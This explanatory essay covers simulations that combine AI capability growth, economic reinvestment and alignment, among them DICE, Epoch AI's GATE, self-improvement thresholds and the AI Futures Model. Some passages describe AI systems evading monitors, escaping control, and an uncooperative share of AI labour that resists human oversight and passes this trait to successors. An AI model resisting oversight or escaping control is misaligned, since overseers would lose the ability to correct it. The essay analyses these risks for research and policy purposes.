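# Simulating AI capability and alignment together in integrated assessment models

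## What these simulations are and what they keep track of

An integrated assessment model is a simulation that joins submodels of different systems, such as an economy and a climate, so that each affects the others. Economists developed the method for climate policy. More recently, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have built similar simulations for AI. In these, the growing abilities of AI systems change how much an economy produces, and so how much it can spend on building better AI. Some simulations also track the safety of the AI systems as a quantity that rises or falls while their abilities grow.

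The most widely used climate model of this type is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (1941–2026) published its first version in 1992. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest one, DICE-2023. It moves forward in steps of five years, and every step runs through the same chain:

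- Workers and capital (machines, buildings and the like) produce the world's output.
- Production releases carbon dioxide, in proportion to output and to the share of emissions that climate policy leaves uncut.
- The carbon accumulates in the air and, after a delay, warms the planet.
- Warming destroys part of the output. The loss is 3.1 percent at 3 °C above preindustrial temperatures. Because it grows with the square of the warming, it reaches 7.0 percent at 4.5 °C.
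- People spend some of what remains on cutting emissions, consume some, and invest the rest in capital for the next step.

In symbols, output after losses is

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) · A · K^γ · L^(1−γ)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and γ sets how much capital contributes relative to labour. Ω is the fraction of output that climate damage destroys, and Λ is the fraction that goes into cutting emissions. If damage takes 3 percent and emission cuts cost 1 percent, the world keeps 0.97 × 0.99, or about 96 percent, of what it could have produced.

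DICE simulates the climate and the economy together, so a carbon tax in the simulation changes the temperature, and the temperature changes later incomes. Without the economic part, the model would need a guess about future emissions, and an economic model alone would leave out the damage from warming.

### The same loop with AI in it

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, applies the method to AI in *GATE* (2025). In this model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI take over more tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested. The central quantity is capability, meaning what AI systems can do. Many models use effective compute as a proxy for capability. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a lab doubles its chips and halves the computation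 its algorithms need for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that AI capability feeds back on itself. In the research loop, better AI systems help to find better algorithms, which make the next systems better still, even if nobody sells anything. In the financial loop, more capable systems earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. The financial loop can operate across a whole economy or inside one company whose revenue pays for its next data centre. Cunningham and colleagues regard the company version as plainly under way already, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

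In the AI loop, growth causes more growth, whereas in DICE's climate loop it causes warming, which slows growth. A small error in the assumed strength of the AI loop therefore gets larger with every round.

### The vocabulary of the models

A *state variable* is a quantity that the simulation carries from one period to the next. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Cai (2025) counts six in the 2016 version of DICE: the capital stock, the carbon in the atmosphere and in two layers of ocean, and the temperatures of the air and the sea. The model calculates the next value of each by a rule. For example, if an economy has capital worth 100, loses 10 to wear and invests 15, it starts the next period with 105. State variables differ from flows such as yearly emissions. If emissions stopped tomorrow, most of the carbon already in the air would still be there. Similarly, a lab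 that stopped its safety research would keep what it had already learned.

A quantity is *endogenous* if the model computes it and *exogenous* if the modeller supplies it. In DICE, temperature is endogenous, while population is exogenous because Barrage and Nordhaus take it from United Nations projections. Modellers choose which quantities to make endogenous, and the choice can change between versions of a model. Earlier versions of DICE took greenhouse gases other than industrial carbon dioxide as given, while DICE-2023 computes most of them.

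No policy inside a simulation can change an exogenous quantity, so it matters a good deal which quantities are exogenous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI lab whose computing power doubles every six months, whatever rule a regulator imposes. Gan can therefore calculate what customers lose when the lab moves chips from serving them to safety research, but the model cannot show whether the lost revenue would leave the lab with fewer chips later.

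An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. Gan sets the elasticity of research speed to research compute at 0.5, so one percent more compute makes research about half a percent faster, and a lab needs four times the compute to double its speed.

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. The loop's strength, meaning the effect of one trip around it, is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.8 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms by 0.5 percent, then the initial efficiency gain speeds up the search by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percent.

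In Gan's scenario, most of the speedup in research over time comes from such a feedback loop. The eightfold growth in compute, at an elasticity of 0.5, makes research 2.8 times as fast. Gan also assumes that the AI systems at the end of the period do research ten times as fast as those at the start with the same compute. Together, the two effects make research 28 times as fast.

### Catastrophe as a rate

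Several of the AI models end in a probability of catastrophe, which usually means a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. They reach it through a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Take a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. Twelve months of 0.01 add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is

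1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11, or about 11 percent.

A 1 percent chance of losing the world each month adds up to a little under 12 percent over a year, because a world can be lost only once. Out of 1,000 identical worlds, about 10 would be lost in the first month, slightly fewer in the second because only 990 are left, and so on.

Modellers work with hazards because hazards, unlike probabilities, add up over time. The difference between the two is large when the danger is large. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Safety work that halved this hazard to 0.69 would lower the probability to 50 percent, whereas halving the probability itself would give 37.5 percent. A hazard rate can also exceed 1. At a rate of 1.2 a month, the chance of catastrophe within one month is 70 percent.

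This device also has a precedent in climate modelling. Cai describes an extension of DICE in which the climate can tip irreversibly, for example through the collapse of an ice sheet. The hazard of tipping is zero up to a threshold temperature and then rises in proportion to the warming above it. Several AI models use the same structure, with capability in place of temperature.

### Why alignment may need to move as well

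Nothing described so far requires a model to track alignment, the degree to which AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and accept correction. A modeller could hold the level of danger fixed, but there are reasons to let it change along with capability.

More capable AI systems can do more harm. In Gan's account, the hazard rises with capability because such systems are more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. But they can also help with safety research, and verbal argument does not settle which effect is stronger. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built its own model because these effects work against each other. Its *dynamical models of ai governability* says that advanced AI will be better both at evading the monitors that look for misbehaviour and at building them, but that whether it actually helps to build them depends on how earlier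 systems turned out.

Capability research and safety research also use the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts from a lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Another percentage point for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay capability. If it comes from capability research, each new level of capability arrives later, which gives safety research more time beforehand. Capability and safety are *coupled*, meaning that the growth or effect of one depends on the level of the other. A model with a fixed level of danger would leave this out, because the same AI system would be equally dangerous whether it arrived next year or three years later.

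Alignment may also need upkeep. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a quantity that maintenance raises and drift lowers. Maintenance adds less as alignment approaches perfection, and drift gets stronger as machine capability moves further ahead of what people can verify. On this view, a developer could align a system well at the start and still see its alignment decline later without making any new mistake.

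The models express the alignment level in three main ways:

- Gan uses a stock of safety knowledge, which research builds up over time and which lowers the hazard from present and later systems.
- EleutherAI divides the AI labour that builds future AI into a cooperative share and an uncooperative share, the second of which resists human oversight and passes that tendency on to its successors.
- Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a level of spending that society chooses, and finds that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

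The stock of knowledge and the cooperative share are different quantities in different units, with no conversion between them. In Gan's main scenario the stock of knowledge can only grow, so the hazard rises only when capability grows faster. A cooperative share, however, can shrink even while safety work continues.

Few models contain every link. The table shows what some of them compute and what their builders supply.

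| Model | Computed inside the model | Supplied from outside | Alignment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (GATE) | Investment, effective compute, automation, output | Compute needed for full automation, limits on chip efficiency | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues, version with economic loops | Algorithms, capability, compute, data, output | Human research labour | None |
| Gan (*Risk Ceilings*) | Capability, safety knowledge, hazard, services to customers | Growth of compute, the rival's distance behind | Stock of safety knowledge |
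| EleutherAI | Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour, coverage of monitoring | Growth of total AI labour, human labour | Cooperative share |

The two models with a full economic loop have no alignment level, and the two with an alignment level take the growth of AI resources as given. Gan's and EleutherAI's are better described as small dynamic models in the spirit of integrated assessment than as full integrated assessment models. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* defends this simplicity by pointing to epidemic curves and climate energy balances, which also reduce a complicated system to a few variables. This is a fair defence of using a simple model, but it gives less support to the model's numbers, because epidemiologists can check their curves against past outbreaks and there is no past loss of control to AI to check against.

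### Choosing the best path or following a rule

The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex 3*, a guide to methods, separates optimisation models from simulation models. Optimisation models search for the path that maximises an objective within given limits, while simulation models calculate how the system behaves under settings the user has fixed.

DICE can either project the effects of a given policy or find the policy that maximises human welfare over time. When Barrage and Nordhaus extend the policies of 2023 indefinitely, warming reaches 3.6 °C above preindustrial levels by 2100, and damage equals 4.4 percent of output. Under the welfare-maximising policy, warming is 2.6 °C and damage is 2.3 percent.

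The planner's answer depends on what the planner values, and above all on the discount rate, which sets how much a future loss counts today. Using the same physics for both estimates, Barrage and Nordhaus put the harm from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 at 32 dollars with a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and 485 dollars at 1 percent.

GATE also has a planner that divides output between consumption and investment. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight, so the model computes how much investment would be worthwhile if everyone knew what AI was going to do. Actual companies may well invest less. Epoch AI offers an optional version in which investors are uncertain and learn over time.

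EleutherAI's model runs without a planner. It uses a few fixed rates, such as how often cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, to simulate where the shares end up.

Between them, Gan's two papers use both approaches. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares set rules, including a twelve-month pause, minimum shares of compute for safety and customers, and a cap on the monthly hazard. Gan tests these rules at fixed settings, so a rule that does badly might do better with other settings. In the paper on allocating compute, a regulator looks for the division of chips that makes catastrophe least likely, subject to a limit on the services customers lose and a maximum delay of twelve months.

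Neither approach models whether anyone would comply. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that every country adopts the same carbon price, and call that assumption highly optimistic. Gan likewise assumes that the lab follows the rule, so the results show what each rule could achieve with full compliance.

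## How capability growth is modelled, and when AI research speeds itself up

Gan's and EleutherAI's models take the growth of AI resources as given. Other models compute it, usually from economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for how research drives economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply this equation to AI. Their central variable is A, the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half the computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

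The equation is

ΔA = L^λ · A^(1−β)

where ΔA is the improvement in algorithms per month and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of researchers. It is below 1 if people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

The other exponent, 1−β, is the elasticity of new progress with respect to existing algorithms. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, by providing better tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. If the two effects combine to give an elasticity of exactly 1, a staff of constant size improves algorithms by the same percentage every month.

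Suppose the elasticity is 0.2. Once A has doubled, the same staff adds 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as much to A each month as before. But A is now twice as large, so its percentage growth falls to 57 percent of the earlier rate. If one doubling took a year, the next takes 21 months. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

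### AI as a research input

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability to the equation as a second source of research, alongside people. This adds the research loop, whichever parts of the research AI takes over. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work that AI could take over into four parts: choosing research ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them and analysing the results.

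Research progress sustains its own acceleration if it keeps speeding up while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay constant. The condition is

s + p · c > 1

- s is the elasticity of progress with respect to existing algorithms, as before.
- p is the elasticity of progress with respect to AI capability.
- c is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms.

In this example, s = 0.2 and c = 1, so 1 percent better algorithms make AI 1 percent more capable. If p is 0.6, the sum is 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, and the condition fails. If the first doubling of A takes 12 months, the next two take 13.8 and 15.8 months. Progress slows even though AI helps a great deal. Without AI, the second doubling would take 21 months.

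If p is 0.9, the sum is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and the condition holds. The doublings now take 12 months, 11.2 months, 10.4 months and so on. Each is shorter than the last by the same ratio, so infinitely many fit into about 15 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. No real algorithm can become infinitely efficient, so at least one of the elasticities has to fall before then.

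Full automation of research does not guarantee that the condition holds, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. If AI has replaced every researcher and the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, it slows down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses an equivalent test, in which the returns to software research must exceed 1. In that model the returns also shrink as software approaches the physical limits of efficiency.

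In a rough calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15 percent increase in research effort for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index. They estimated that the actual increase since early 2025 was about 9 percent per point, and thought it was rising.

Moving s to the other side turns the condition into a ratio:

p · c / (1 − s) > 1

The ratio equals 0.75 and 1.125 in the two examples. This form makes it easy to add the financial loop. Cunningham and colleagues add one term for the chips and data used for training and another for the chips used for research. A research loop with a ratio of 0.75 would therefore become self-sustaining if the two financial terms together added more than 0.25.

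Elasticities can also change over time. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but improving it further can't bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too.

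They also separate narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. The research loop requires only narrow capability, so AI could get better at AI research at an accelerating rate while its usefulness elsewhere, such as in a hospital, grew much more slowly.

### Burtsev's ratio and the hidden threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by a different route. The idea resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which says how many people each infected person infects. Burtsev's version measures whether a small gain in AI research ability leads to a larger or a smaller gain in the next round of development:

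R = χa / σ

Here, a is the boost that a gain in AI ability could give to later research. χ is the fraction of that boost that gets through review, testing and integration into the next system. σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

Suppose a is 1.2, σ is 0.8 and half of the potential boost gets through. Then R = 0.5 × 1.2 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the lab improves its review process and 75 percent gets through, R rises to 1.125. The lab has then crossed the threshold, even though its AI is no more capable than before. This is why Burtsev ties the start of self-amplifying improvement to the whole research process rather than to a particular level of machine intelligence.

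The two ratios match those in the earlier examples because the two conditions are closely related. If Burtsev's measure of capability is the logarithm of A, then σ corresponds to 1 − s and χa to p · c, and the conditions give the same answer. Burtsev's version also includes the time a gain takes to improve the research system. This delay doesn't change the threshold, but it affects how quickly anyone would notice that a lab had crossed it.

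If a lab's algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient every year, with R = 1.125, σ = 0.8 and a delay of six months, Burtsev's formula implies that an extra 1 percent of capability grows to only about 1.07 percent after a year. Ordinary variation in funding, staffing and luck would easily hide an effect that small.

A lab can also advance very fast while it is below the threshold. In the basic model, more chips and staff speed up progress, but they use up the easy discoveries sooner, and R stays the same. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a steep benchmark curve alone which side of the threshold a lab is on, and a rule triggered by visible acceleration would take effect late.

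The delay also limits the speed of growth above the threshold. However many chips a lab has, an extra gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle. If R is 1.125 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow by at most 12.5 percent per cycle.

A period of self-amplification can also end on its own. Burtsev's reference scenarios use a capability scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the current research approach. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level competence, is at 0.5 and superintelligence is at 0.8. Progress gets harder as capability grows, with σ rising from 2 today to 4 at AGI and 10 at superintelligence. If χa stays at 5, R is 2.5 today, 1.25 at AGI and 0.5 at superintelligence. Improvement would stop amplifying itself at 0.6 on the scale, between AGI and superintelligence, although a scientific breakthrough could extend the scale.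 Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates.

Several labs can also cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. If two labs each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's advances, the combined ratio is 1.1. A regulator who measured each lab separately would conclude that both were below the threshold.

### The AI Futures Model

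To estimate when AI will reach a given level, modellers simulate the whole path of progress, since a threshold only indicates whether progress will accelerate. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who researches how fast AI could advance, built an influential early simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute and the current level of automation. Their output determines how much capital, compute and automation are available in the next step.

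Davidson estimated the compute needed for AGI from comparisons with the human brain, and the model originally put AGI at 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with newer data the model gives median dates for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds on this work. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that it published in April 2025. Its model leaves out hardware research and the wider economy, and describes software research in more detail. It also replaces the brain comparison with trends in what AI systems can already do. It tracks five milestones:

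| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Its research judgment matches that of the best human researcher, and it can do all AI research without people |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | It is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
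| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | It is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The *takeoff period* is the time between the Automated Coder, an AI that writes code, and TED-AI, an AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. A short takeoff period would leave little time for safety research between the two.

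#### Coding

The first version of the model used time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. A time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes these measurements. But nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also objects that one uncertain assumption about the trend can move the estimated arrival from 2028 to 2049.

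In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simplified version uses estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

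In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off above 100 percent, so AI passes full automation at a definite level of capability. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100 percent, a few important tasks would always be left for people.

The second new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same few forecasters chose the parameters for all three methods, partly by intuition.

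#### Research taste

Because coding is only part of research, the model separately tracks research taste, which is skill at choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a lab set up experiments faster, and better taste helps it make more progress with each one. The forecasters estimate that the best researcher's taste is worth about four times the median researcher's.

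The time from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is at the start, and how fast that taste improves. After the Superhuman AI Researcher, improvements in taste alone are enough to accelerate research if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It is another version of the threshold in the previous models, with taste as the part of capability that feeds back into research. When taste improves too slowly, the acceleration in the simulations dies out, and AI reaches superintelligence only as the lab adds compute.

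The August version also simulates the training of the leading model. In earlier versions, a better algorithm improved AI immediately, but in reality a lab first has to train a new model with it. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower, for the same reason that the delay does in Burtsev's model.

The AI Futures Model has no alignment level. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thinks alignment could still affect the timing. If companies cannot trust what their AI systems write, coding uplift may grow more slowly than the trend suggests. In that case, better alignment would speed up capability growth.

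#### The latest results

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the most recent forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responding to a METR report from November 2026. The report estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the forecast chance of this happening by November was less than 4 percent even under Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group.

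They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the implied growth between May and November was slower than in most of the other runs.

I am wary of the February date. If less than 4 percent of the simulations fit the evidence, either the true parameters lie at the edge of what the forecasters thought possible or the model's structure is wrong, and filtering can correct only the first problem. Lifland and colleagues looked into what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. But their wider case does not depend on the filtered model. Simple extrapolations of research taste, productivity and the share of research that Anthropic has automated give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues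 think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and that TED-AI has a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

The second of these forecasts also assumes that narrow capability in AI research will lead to broad capability. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress often accept that AI will automate this research, but doubt that the resulting systems will soon master other fields, where data may be hard to collect. The AI Futures Project describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

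### The compute bottleneck

Finding better algorithms requires experiments, which need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of its models. If AI labour multiplies while the number of chips stays the same, the added AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

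How serious this is depends on how well labour can replace compute. The table shows total research effort, relative to today, when research labour grows and compute stays constant, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

| How well labour replaces compute | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
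| Moderately (elasticity of substitution 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |
| Perfectly | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, so p falls towards zero and the research loop fades. At 1, the Cobb-Douglas case that METR uses in its simpler model, extra labour always helps, though by less and less. Economists have tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research, but according to Cunningham and colleagues the results are inconclusive.

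Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of compute, and argues that this rules out the strongest versions of the objection. If research speed follows research effort, a twofold speed-up would require unlimited labour under the assumptions in the table's second row. But a milder bottleneck could still appear later. If compute had a weight of 25 percent instead of 50, the ceiling would be a fourfold increase, well above a twofold speed-up. Davidson considers a later bottleneck plausible, and regards an intelligence explosion as more likely than before but far from inevitable.

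Research taste can partly solve the problem, because a lab that chooses its experiments better needs fewer of them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also expects labs with abundant AI labour to move towards research that uses less compute, a shift the model does not include.

Some algorithms may work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, capability can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms become. Davidson accepts that progress might be much slower if training compute stopped growing, but notes that METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks.

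Tadepalli disputes the premise of Davidson's reply and thinks growth in experimental compute is a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the twofold speed-up is much weaker evidence of what AI labour can do with a fixed number of chips, and further acceleration would depend on how many more chips Anthropic could get.

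## From AI capability to automated work, output and reinvestment

The number of chips a lab can get depends on how much the world spends on making them. Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) computes that spending and its effects on the economy. The simulation covers the whole world, starts in 2025 with $110 trillion in output and 3.6 billion workers, and runs in one-year steps.

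Every year a planner divides output among consumption, chips, research into better chips, research into better algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides computing power between training new AI systems and running existing ones.

### From money to effective compute

At the start, a dollar buys chips that can do about 10^18 calculations a year. Epoch AI bases this figure on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does 10^15 calculations a second. Hardware efficiency, H, then grows with research spending:

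growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · R^λ

- R is yearly spending on chip research.
- λ is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to that spending. Its default value is 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by about 10 percent.
- φ sets how much harder progress gets as chips improve. At the default of 0.08, each doubling of H slows progress by about 5 percent.
- θ is a constant that makes H grow by 27.5 percent a year at the start, in line with recent experience.

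This is Jones's research equation with money in place of researchers. The efficiency of algorithms, S, follows the same rule with different numbers. It initially grows by 70 percent a year, but each doubling slows progress by about 20 percent. Growth in chip and algorithm efficiency slows further as each approaches its assumed limit, which is 100,000 times the 2025 level for chips and 10,000 times for algorithms.

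The chip stock, Q, is the number of calculations that all the world's chips can do in a year:

change in Q = H · I − 0.3 · Q

Here I is the value of the new chips at list price, and 30 percent of the old stock wears out or fails each year. Effective compute is Q · S, so better algorithms improve every chip already in a data centre, while a better chip design improves only chips bought later. GATE also limits the usable stock, because the planet can shed only so much of the heat that chips give off, but that limit is far above today's stock.

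Fast expansion costs extra. Chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised machines and materials. For each dollar's worth of chips at list price, the world pays

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

where x is the yearly addition as a fraction of the existing stock. The constant a is the time the industry needs to expand without much strain, by default two years, and χ = 4 sets how steeply the costs rise. The table shows the results.

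| Yearly addition to the chip stock | Average cost of a dollar's worth of chips | Cost of the last dollar's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.34 | $1.73 |
| 50% | $3.75 | $8 |
| 100% | $10 | $27 |

The two years come from data on 635 factory projects, but the steepness is a judgment. Epoch AI uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and assumes chips are considerably harder to scale up.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

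GATE lines up all the tasks in the economy from the easiest for AI to the hardest. The fraction that AI can do, f, depends on the compute that has gone into training:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · (log C − log C_low) / (log C_full − log C_low)

C is training compute, adjusted upwards because an AI system can do harder tasks if it runs for longer. By default, using 100,000 times more compute to run a system can substitute for using about 300 times more to train it. AI does 10 percent of tasks when C is below C_low (roughly 10^30.6 calculations by default) and all of them when C is above C_full (10^36.5 by default). Between these thresholds, each tenfold increase in training compute automates about another 15 percent of the economy's tasks.

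The upper threshold comes from a 2020 estimate based largely on comparisons with evolution and, as in Davidson's model, with the human brain. Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible, a 100-million-fold range.

Once AI can do a task, the planner can assign "digital workers" to it:

digital workers = compute spent on running AI for the task / compute needed to match one person for a year

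Matching one person takes from 10^15 calculations a year for the easiest tasks, such as recognising printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest. The 10^28 calculations a year available for running AI in 2025 could therefore supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest tasks, but only 10,000 for the hardest, even if AI could already do them.

Training compute and runtime compute can partly substitute for each other. If a task calls for ten times as much training compute as the current AI system has had, the system can still do it by using 100 times the normal runtime compute. More training reduces the runtime compute needed.

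### From automated tasks to output

GATE combines human and digital workers into one quantity, effective labour:

E = (average of n^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here n is the total number of human and digital workers on a task. The parameter ρ sets how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Its default value of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so tasks are poor substitutes for each other. For example, a hospital with unlimited paperwork capacity still needs nurses. Economists call the resulting drag on growth the Baumol effect.

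Output is then

Y = A · E^0.65 · K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital and A is total factor productivity, the amount of output that a given quantity of labour and capital produces. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, but the default leaves it out.

The tasks that AI cannot do limit how much automating the other tasks can increase effective labour. The table shows the maximum increase possible, compared with an economy without automation, if every automated task had unlimited digital workers.

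| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

At full automation the limit disappears, because the economy can build workers the way it builds machines. The default setting lets displaced workers change tasks instantly, and an optional setting stops them from changing at all. Epoch AI considers neither realistic and offers them as the two extremes.

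The results depend heavily on ρ, and a single value may not be enough. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) point out that GATE assumes the same elasticity between every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. They add that automating a task may produce little of value. For example, software now writes most of their podcast's transcript, but without the software they would probably not have one.

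Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, is concerned instead that ρ stays constant over time, even though the relationship between people and AI will probably change. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them. Golub thinks a changing ρ could overturn many of the model's qualitative results.

### One extra dollar

Suppose the world is adding chips equal to half its existing stock in a year, and the planner spends one more dollar on chips. At that pace, an additional dollar's worth of chips costs eight dollars, so the planner's dollar buys 12.5 cents' worth. Those chips can do about 1.25 × 10^17 calculations a year.

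The planner could use them to run AI on the hardest tasks it can do in 2025. They would supply about 16 digital workers, but output would hardly rise. Such tasks already have far more digital workers than the economy can use, and the tasks humans do are what limit output.

The other choice is to use the chips for training. This adds nothing to output in the first year, but it brings the next round of automation slightly closer. After a year 30 percent of the chips have failed, but better algorithms let each remaining chip do 1.7 times as much effective work, so together they deliver 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19 times the original effective compute.

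Investment in AI pays off when AI learns a task that people used to do. Digital workers take over the task, the people they displace move to the remaining tasks, and output rises. The planner consumes part of the extra output and invests the rest in chips, research and ordinary capital, which starts the cycle again.

The returns come late, so the planner invests long before AI earns much. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by two of GATE's builders (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), puts the world's total pay for labour at about 50 trillion dollars a year, much of which AI would capture under full automation. Reaching full automation even one year sooner could therefore justify enormous spending.

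### The baseline results

When Epoch AI released the model in March 2025, it reported that simulated economic growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year. Even with modest returns to research, effective compute in the simulation grew enough within two decades to automate most tasks.

Potlogea and Ho gave more detail in June:

- World output grows by 23 percent in 2027.
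- Growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks.
- Growth passes 30 percent a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent.
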